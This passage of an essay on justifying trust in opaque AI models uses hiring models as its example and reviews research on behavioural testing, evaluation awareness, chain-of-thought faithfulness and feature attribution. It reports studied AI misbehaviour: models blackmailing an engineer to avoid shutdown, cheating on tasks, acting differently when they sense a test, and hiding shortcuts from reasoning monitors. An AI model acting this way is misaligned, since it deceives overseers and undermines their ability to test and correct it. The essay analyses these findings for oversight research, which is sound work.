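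A reliabilist could say that the network reliably predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die at home. Caruana partly agrees, since the same predictions would suit an insurer deciding how much money to set aside. On the reliabilist view, someone who thought hard about where the data came from could have spotted the danger without reading any model. That may be true, but in Caruana's account the surprising rule led the team to ask the doctors. Reading a model helped them notice that it predicted something other than what they cared about.

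The case also bears on the claim that models people can understand are less accurate. On the data that Caruana and colleagues reused, the networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. The new readable model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana says it is as accurate as the best of the old networks. So the loss of accuracy was substantial on one dataset in the 1990s and had roughly vanished on another by 2015. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. But this example used 46 well-chosen facts about each patient, and it gives little indication of how much accuracy a readable model would lose on protein structures or the full text of a résumé.

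### Two hiring models with the same record

Suppose a software company knows whether each of its past applicants could do the job, and has two models that were right about all of them. The skill model uses applicants' results on a programming exercise. The proxy model uses the age at which they began to program, the proxy for sex mentioned earlier. In the company's records, the applicants who could do the job were exactly those who had started before the age of 15.

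Then a college opens a good programming course for adults, and 200 new people apply.

| New applicants | Number | Skill model | Proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job, started early | 60 | accepts | accepts |
| Able to do the job, started late | 40 | accepts | rejects |
| Unable to do the job, started late | 100 | rejects | rejects |

The skill model is right about all 200 and the proxy model about 160. If 30 of the 40 able late starters are women, the proxy model has turned away mostly women.

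If reliability is just past success, the company was equally justified in believing both models before the course opened. Durán's definition allows a better conclusion. If able late starters belong to the appropriate range of cases, the proxy model never had the right propensity, and its perfect record was luck. But the company could not have learned this from the record. Many reliabilists accept that a person can be justified without being able to tell that she is. That may be fine as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help a company decide which model to use.

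The company could still have told the models apart without looking inside them, by inventing an applicant who did well on the exercise but started programming at 25 and running both models on her application. But someone would have had to think of varying the starting age. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, with far more combinations than anyone can try, and no finite set of tests can rule out every hidden difference of this kind.

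Durán discusses a real model that resembles the proxy model. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the same measure as the pneumonia models. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some pattern in the photographs and had not merely memorised them. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's classification of someone as a criminal would justify believing that they are one. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

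That verdict seems right, but it challenges the idea that outsiders can judge reliability without knowing how a model works. Durán can dismiss the network because its inputs are known and none of them is a sensible basis for the conclusion. But if the software company gave both of its models the exercise results and the starting ages, a list of inputs would not distinguish them. The company would need to know which input each model used. It could find out by running targeted tests or looking inside the models, but not from high accuracy and a sensible list of inputs alone.

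If the college had never opened its course, the proxy model might have gone on making perfect decisions. The reason for a rejection would still matter to the people it rejected. An applicant who is told she did badly on the exercise can practise or dispute the marking, but she can do nothing if she is told she started programming too late.

### What a rejected applicant is owed

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in a model's output, but deny that it can justify a decision that changes someone's life. They argue that the person must be able to contest such a decision and that somebody must be answerable for it. Their example is a score that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again. The score may accurately predict the rearrest rate in a group of 10,000 prisoners, but a particular prisoner can't reason with the model or tell it about extenuating circumstances.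 They propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model. These procedures need not include an explanation of the model's parameters.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing an algorithm from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while another might wait for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both may believe the algorithm, and a complete explanation of how it works would not settle which of them is right.

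It is less clear how much explanation an applicant needs to contest a rejection. She could check that the employer used the right information about her, ask a person to reconsider, or offer to do a trial task. None of this requires anyone to understand the model. But if the proxy model rejected her for her starting age, rerunning it with her other details corrected won't change the result. A human reviewer will help only if he judges her afresh instead of deferring to the score. *"Just" accuracy?*, a paper on the allocation of medical resources, takes the stronger position that procedural fairness requires explainability.

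Recruiters don't always give their real reasons either, so a right to the true cause of every rejection would be hard to honour with or without a model. A more modest claim is that applicants should know which considerations may count against them and have some way to show that the employer relied on others. Even this requires someone to find out what the model responds to. An applicant who sees only her own rejection can't do that, so the employer, the vendor or an outside auditor has to.

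### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that this trust is more than reliance. A scientist whose colleague invents data is betrayed, not just disappointed as a climber would be if her rope broke. Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but they can usually trust someone who does and who takes responsibility for the design. When a model is opaque even to its developers, there is no such person. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but objects that it fails to distinguish trust from reliance and ignores responsibility.

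One reply is that people can take responsibility for testing a model without understanding it. If the people who chose the data and reported the error rates lied or were careless, other scientists can hold them to account. Drug companies answer for their trials in much the same way. This addresses much of the problem, but Koskinen is also concerned about value judgements that can arise inside a model. Developers may decide openly that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. But training may also produce a model that misses more tumours in one kind of patient than in another, without anyone choosing that trade-off or knowing about it.

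Koskinen does not object to scientists using opaque models to come up with ideas that they then justify by other means. AlphaGeometry, another of Beisbart's examples, proves theorems in Euclidean geometry, and a reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Similarly, a biologist can confirm a structure from AlphaFold in the laboratory. If she builds on the prediction without checking it, her justification depends on AlphaFold's track record. A reliabilist would accept that as enough, but Koskinen would still ask who can take responsibility for the result.

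Employers that use a model to reject applicants nearly always rely on the model itself, and they have a much weaker track record to cite.

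## What testing a model's behaviour can and cannot show

An employer with no track record for a model can start building one in an afternoon by running the model on thousands of test applications and recording the scores. This is a behavioural test, which looks only at what a model outputs for given inputs. It works even if nobody understands the model and the vendor keeps its parameters secret. How much the scores prove depends partly on arithmetic and partly on an assumption about how the model behaves outside tests.

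### What a clean run establishes

Suppose a tester takes 3,000 real CVs from men, makes a copy of each with the name changed to a woman's, and runs the model on both versions. A trial counts as a failure if the two scores differ by more than five points. If the model passes every trial, it may still fail occasionally, but the result puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model passes all 3,000 trials in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that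 its failure rate is no more than about 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would show no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.1%. That probability would also depend on how likely such a model was to fail, judged before the test. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

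The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the CVs come from people who trained abroad, the test includes only 60 of them, and 60 clean trials put the group's failure rate below about 5%. An employer with 100,000 applicants a year would have 2,000 from this group. Both limits then allow about 100 failures a year, so the tester can't rule out that all of them fall on people who trained abroad. Random sampling would need 150,000 trials to lower the group's limit to 0.1%. Deliberately collecting 3,000 of their CVs would be much faster, but the tester has to think of checking this group.

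The limit also depends on whether the trials are independent. A tester might produce 3,000 trials from only 30 CVs by trying 100 pairs of names on each. If the model's response to a name depends mostly on the rest of the CV, the 100 trials on each CV will nearly always agree. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%.

These limits apply to real applicants only if the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, gives three ways safety tests of language models can fall short of this: they may miss some kinds of situation, they may be unrepresentative of ordinary use, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. The paper proposes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and simulating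 how the new model would behave in them. An employer could similarly run a new model on last month's applications before putting it into service.

### Why different models pass the same tests

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, and hearing the total again doesn't help. When we test a model, the unknown is how it behaves on every possible input, but the data cover only the inputs tested.

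Even a small hiring model with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different applications. Testing 3,000 of them leaves 1,045,576 untested. A rule could accept or reject each of these, so 2<sup>1,045,576</sup> different rules are consistent with every test result.

But training would never produce most of those rules, because it tends to favour simpler patterns than, for example, a sensible rule with randomly scattered exceptions. The counting argument therefore matters only if the rules that training does produce can also give the same results on the tests but different results elsewhere.

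In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that such models could behave very differently once conditions changed, even when their training differed only in the random numbers it started from. The two hiring models with the same perfect record were an invented example of this problem, but D'Amour and colleagues found it in real systems, including ones for medical images.

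Their remedy was to test models under more varied conditions. That works less well if a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about this possibility. The theorem is about alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend in every situation, but the reasoning applies equally to a claim such as "this model never marks anyone down for being a woman".

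In the theorem, an evaluation regime is a testing procedure that produces a finite set of possible conversations between tester and model. A hypothesis is an account of how a model behaves in every conversation, including those that no test covers. A signal is any information available to the model that correlates with whether it is being tested, such as an oddly artificial prompt. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if it doesn't recognise the test in any richer sense. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent if they give every possible set of test results the same probability, and a hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

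Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in all the tested conversations, whatever signal the test gives off, but differently in some others.

It follows that no behavioural test under that regime can establish which of the two models the tester has.

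In the proof, the probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of each of the tester's messages and each of the model's replies, averaged over the signals that the test might give off. The tester's messages follow the same procedure for both models, and by the third assumption the replies have the same probabilities too. So any given conversation is as likely with one model as with the other, and so is any score or summary based on the conversations. A method that flags the bad model 30% of the time will also flag the good one 30% of the time.

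The proof is short because its third assumption, that two such models are possible, is already close to the conclusion. The proof would also work without the second assumption, since two models that ignore all signals but disagree about one untested CV are just as hard to tell apart. A tester can find that disagreement by trying the CV. But more testing may not reveal a difference that depends on the signal, because an evaluation-aware model could give the same CV one score in the test and another in real use.

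Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility proof. It would not apply if something other than the tests, such as a well-understood tendency of training, determined how a model behaves outside them. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training produces evaluation-aware models, but Santos-Grueiro shows with a small language model that ordinary training methods can produce one.

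In a toy example from the paper, a program has to cross a grid with deadly lava on it. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use do. One program avoids lava everywhere. Another uses the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce, because it also aims to save steps. All three could pass every test, and the rule of three would put their failure rates below 0.3%. Yet the second program would fail in about half of the real layouts. Testing it on 20 layouts without guardrails would probably reveal this, but testing it on another 1,000 with guardrails would not.

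The example also explains why Santos-Grueiro calls tests necessary but insufficient. A program that avoids lava everywhere must pass any fair test of avoiding lava, so a program that fails doesn't avoid lava everywhere. Adding layouts without guardrails rules out more programs. But different programs can pass the same tests, and some of them may behave badly in conditions nobody has tried. If a hiring model reliably scores the same CV lower under a woman's name, later tests can't undo that failure, but a model that passes could still fail a later test.

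The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can shift between tests and use. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that the signal carries about whether a test is under way. Let *V* be the largest difference in the probability of any kind of output between tests and use. Then *V* is at most √(2*I*). If the signal carries no information, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same way in both.

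Even a weak signal that a model is being tested can allow its failure rate to be much higher in real use than in tests. Suppose tests and real cases are equally common, and the signal correctly distinguishes them 55% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.005 and *V* can be as large as 0.1. A model that passed 3,000 trials would have a failure rate below 0.1% in tests, but its failure rate in real use could be guaranteed only to be below 10.1%. To limit the possible shift to 0.1 percentage points, the signal could be right no more than 50.05% of the time. These figures describe the worst case, based on what an evaluation-aware model could do with the signal. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do anything similar.

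### What happens when models detect a test

Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

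That number doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use. If the model considered the same possibility in 96% of its real work, the thought would carry no information about whether a test was under way, and *I* would be zero. The figure also doesn't show that the thought changed what the model did. AISI's wider concern is oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

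Testers can't count on a model's answers to show that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on those disclosures would have missed most of the cases.

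The effect of test awareness on a model's behaviour matters more than the awareness itself, and developers publish less about it. For the finished Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state and reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. The complaint is fair, because audit results are too favourable if awareness makes a model more careful, and may be too unfavourable if it makes the model treat a scenario as a game.

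*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated less often when told that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding a line about the benchmark at the top of the task cut the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and tried only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. peralice calls the results very tentative.

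A larger comparison at OpenAI points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models whose output most often misdescribed the test's purpose.

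Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction. A model's belief about a test's objective may therefore matter more than whether it detects the test. That could also help explain peralice's result, since the added line referred to a benchmark that measured behaviour, which reveals much of the objective.

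The obvious danger in auditing a hiring model is that the test will look like a test of bias. Showing a language model two CVs side by side, identical except for the names "Emily" and "Michael", gives a strong hint about the right answer. The auditor can remove most of the hint by submitting one CV at a time, in the employer's usual format and with the usual instructions, because a real CV with a changed first name looks much like any other application. Safety researchers have a harder job because they often need to know how a model would act in rare and dangerous situations, which they have to stage.

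### Training to pass the test

Developers also use test results to decide how to train a model. A school can raise its exam results by teaching the subject or by drilling old exam papers, and it may not be possible to tell which it did from the marks alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic.

In 2025, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could serve their goals by unethical means. Some of them, including Claude models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train Claude on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples, each showing a model resisting a very similar temptation, and trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on them. Its rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma fell only from 22% to 15%.

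They then trained the model on examples in which it also reasoned about its values and explained its choice. Misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues regard this kind of training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

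Another set of examples, in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did better. The model itself faces no temptation and takes no action, so these examples look quite unlike the test. But they matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model had the best overall score in an automated audit. The quality of the reasons in the answers seems to have mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

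Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, together cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

The low score was therefore reasonable evidence of a broader improvement in the model trained on advice, because nothing in its training resembled the test. For the model trained on dilemmas like those in the test, the score mostly showed how it handled that kind of dilemma. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

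Training against tests does not always fail in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. For each, they had AI agents look for training methods that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a trick that beats one test is less likely to beat them all. However, they studied only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and they report these wider improvements only for the best methods, so a typical fix may not carry over.

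Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict how a model will behave in new settings.

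If an audit finds that a hiring model scores CVs differently when they carry women's first names, the vendor might train it on thousands of CVs with swapped names until the difference disappears. The model would then pass the original audit, but it might still mark down CVs that mention women's colleges. To find out, the employer would need a test that was not used in training.

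## What explanations and inspection of the model's internals add

An employer can test whether a model gives lower scores to CVs that mention women's colleges, but only if the employer thinks to check for this. An explanation of how the model reaches its scores would help the employer decide what to test. Researchers have tried to get such explanations by estimating how much each input contributed to a score, building models simple enough to read, having language models write out their reasoning, and examining the activity inside models. Each approach can reveal things that the scores alone do not, but each can also produce a false explanation that looks as convincing as a true one.

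### Dividing a score among its inputs

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output. SHAP, a widely used tool for this, is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Take the model described earlier that penalises career breaks only under a woman's name:

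| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 70 | 70 |
| Woman's name | 70 | 60 |

The applicant's CV, with a woman's name and a career break, scores 60. The method compares it with another CV, for instance one with a man's name and no break, which scores 70. It then changes the comparison CV into hers one input at a time. If the name changes first, the score stays at 70, and adding the break then lowers it by 10 points. If the break is added first, the score again stays at 70, and changing the name lowers it by 10. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders, which here is −5 for the name and −5 for the break. These values add up to −10, the whole difference between the two scores. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to score, so the software estimates the averages from a sample.

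The −5 next to the name is useful to an auditor, but a second model that deducts five points for a woman's name and five for a career break, whatever else is on the CV, would give this applicant the same attribution of −5 and −5. A woman without a career break would lose nothing under the first model and five points under the second. The auditor can't tell from the attribution which model is in use, but could tell from the four scores in the table, all of which the method had to compute to produce the attribution.

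The attributions also depend on the choice of comparison. Compared with a woman who has no career break, the applicant gets −10 for the break and 0 for her name. A vendor could then accurately report that her name had an attribution of zero.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such problems are very general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score over some baseline set of cases. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

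An example with a single input gives the idea of the proof. Suppose two models score applicants only on years of experience, and the baseline consists of five past applicants:

| Years of experience | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Model D | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Both models give a score of 60 to someone with five years of experience, and both models' scores average 50 across the baseline. Any complete method must therefore assign her experience +10 under either model. Yet two more years would raise her score under Model C and lower it under Model D. If someone tells her "experience: +10", she will probably conclude that more experience would help.

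Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart near a given case, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains two models that behave in those two ways and get the same attribution. In the worst case, a user who relies on the attribution alone to decide whether a model has some behaviour therefore does no better than tossing a coin. Her sensitivity (the chance that she detects the behaviour when the model has it) and specificity (the chance that she rules it out when the model doesn't) add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also achieves 1.

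The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks, which are flexible enough, but not to linear models, which these methods describe correctly. It does not show whether training tends to avoid the models that these methods get wrong. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, which use only small changes around the case in question, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

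People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero don't show this, for much the same reason that an attribution of 0 for the applicant's name wouldn't show that the model ignores names.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. On a CV, "women's" and "softball" might then share one score. This would avoid dividing the score arbitrarily between them, but would not show which word the model responds to.

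Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. This is in effect a behavioural test, so an employer who wants to know whether names affect scores would do better to swap the names than to rely on an explanation. Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal something the employer had not thought to test.

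### Finding a cue nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue. They planted such cues in sets of images and trained models on them. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray from before puberty in a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age. Other models learned from images with added stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it predict the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

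The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that supposedly mattered, concept scores estimate how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and influence rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction. On X-rays that carried the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. But someone who didn't know about the tag might look only at ordinary X-rays, and on those none of the methods gave a clear warning. The blur was hard to detect even for people who knew about it. Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that didn't use it.

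In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Those who did not know about the planted cues gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of the explanations. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who knew about the cues, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

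*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images, so their results may not carry over to text. But some cues in CVs resemble the blur because no single word carries them. If a hiring model favours long CVs, a display that highlights important words could give an auditor no reason to consider length.

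### Models that people can read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that always matched the model's output would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful inputs. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

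D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification supports the claim that many models can do equally well, but it does not show that any of them are simple. The pneumonia data are better evidence that a simple model can compete, since a readable model roughly matched the best of the old networks. In the attribution experiments, some methods worked better on tables than on images, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because networks trained on tables often learn quite simple rules. If so, a simple model could replace many of those networks with little loss of accuracy.

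A concept bottleneck model can turn free text, such as a CV, into a table of meaningful inputs. It first rates the text on named concepts, then bases its decision only on those ratings. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, built such models from RoBERTa, a small language model. For film reviews, they had ChatGPT propose 208 concepts, possibly including ones like "praises the acting". A second program scored how closely each training review matched each concept. They then trained RoBERTa to reproduce these scores, and trained a weighted sum, whose weights anyone can read, to turn its ratings into a verdict on the film.

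The readable models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on four tasks that involved sorting reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries. The readable model was right 94.8% of the time on film reviews, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary one, and 94.7% of the time on news stories, compared with 94.8%. This is good evidence that the method loses little accuracy when sorting texts into familiar categories. Judging applicants may be harder, because people disagree more about the right answer.

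How Sun and colleagues reached these figures would matter a great deal in hiring. Their first version was 1 to 5% less accurate than the ordinary model, and they closed the gap by using the correct labels to adjust the concept scores before training. If a concept belonged to positive reviews, such as good acting, they set its score to zero for every negative review, even one that praised the acting.

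In hiring, "leadership experience" would presumably be a concept for the applicants whom managers hired. The same adjustment would set the leadership score to zero for everyone they rejected, including able women with years of leadership experience. A model trained on these scores could learn to give women lower ratings for leadership. An auditor who read the final weights would see only that leadership counts in an applicant's favour, which seems fair. The bias would be in the language model that produces the ratings, which is still opaque. Sun and colleagues did not apply their method to hiring, so nobody knows how large this effect would be. An employer could check for it by asking people to rate leadership in a sample of anonymised CVs and comparing their ratings with the model's.

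### What a language model writes before it answers

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is in plain words and looks like an explanation of the answer. It may well contribute to the answer, because each new word the model produces depends on the text so far. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

A common test of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. Anthropic applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the model switched its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

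*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a later study of open-weight models, found that they mentioned hints far more often. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of them, but the final answer did so in only 33%. An employer who sees only the final answer and its justification would miss most of these influences.

The study looked for keywords from the hint, and a model can mention a hint without stating that it followed it, so the 88% does not show that these models disclosed what decided their answers. For example, a hiring model's reasoning might mention that the recruiter likes one candidate, then give only her experience as the reason for recommending her.

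*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) uses a stricter measure: whether the reasoning records the decision to follow a cue. If a model follows a recruiter's preference in 60% of cases and records that decision in 70% of those, it follows the preference without recording the decision in 18% of all cases (0.6 × 0.3). The study finds that faithfulness differs between cues in a user's message and cues in material that a software tool returns. An employer that tests only the recruiter's instructions therefore can't assume that the result holds for notes in an applicant's file.

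A model could mention every influence and still write reasoning that has little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing a reasoning step changed the answer. Three of the four models in one experiment, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Claude Opus model, seemed to depend little on their written steps. Even for reviews with conflicting evidence, such as bad acting but a beautiful story, removing a step changed their answers only 28 to 35% of the time. For the fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. These figures may understate how much the reasoning matters, since removing one step can leave the answer unchanged if another step makes the same point.

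A cue can also make the written reasoning matter less to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) added a cue to 100 questions. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 of them and had already preferred it on another 37. In both groups, the cue sharply reduced the number of written reasoning steps that affected the answer, even though the answer itself stayed the same on those 37 questions.

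*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that chains of thought leading to opposite answers to the same question were 96% as similar to each other as chains leading to the same answer. Only GPT-4o wrote significantly different reasoning when its answer changed. If hiring models behave the same way, a recruiter could find nearly identical arguments for a recommendation and a rejection.

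Even so, chains of thought are worth reading. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on models that cheated by ending software tests early to make their work seem to pass. A monitoring program given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%. An unfaithful chain of thought may still contain evidence of misbehaviour, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

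Training can destroy the evidence in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

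If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had stopped the penalty from affecting the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the run with the error. The run with the error was small and did not contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A vendor that penalised its hiring model for mentioning an applicant's sex could similarly end up with a model that still used the applicant's sex but no longer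 mentioned it.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning surprisingly well. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew about this ability when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

### A judgement that the answers do not show

Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that carry information about the input, instead of what the model writes. They can look for individual neurons whose activity people can interpret, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations.

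Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems. Each asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. In half of the problems it did, and in the other half one change had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its answers showed no ability to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

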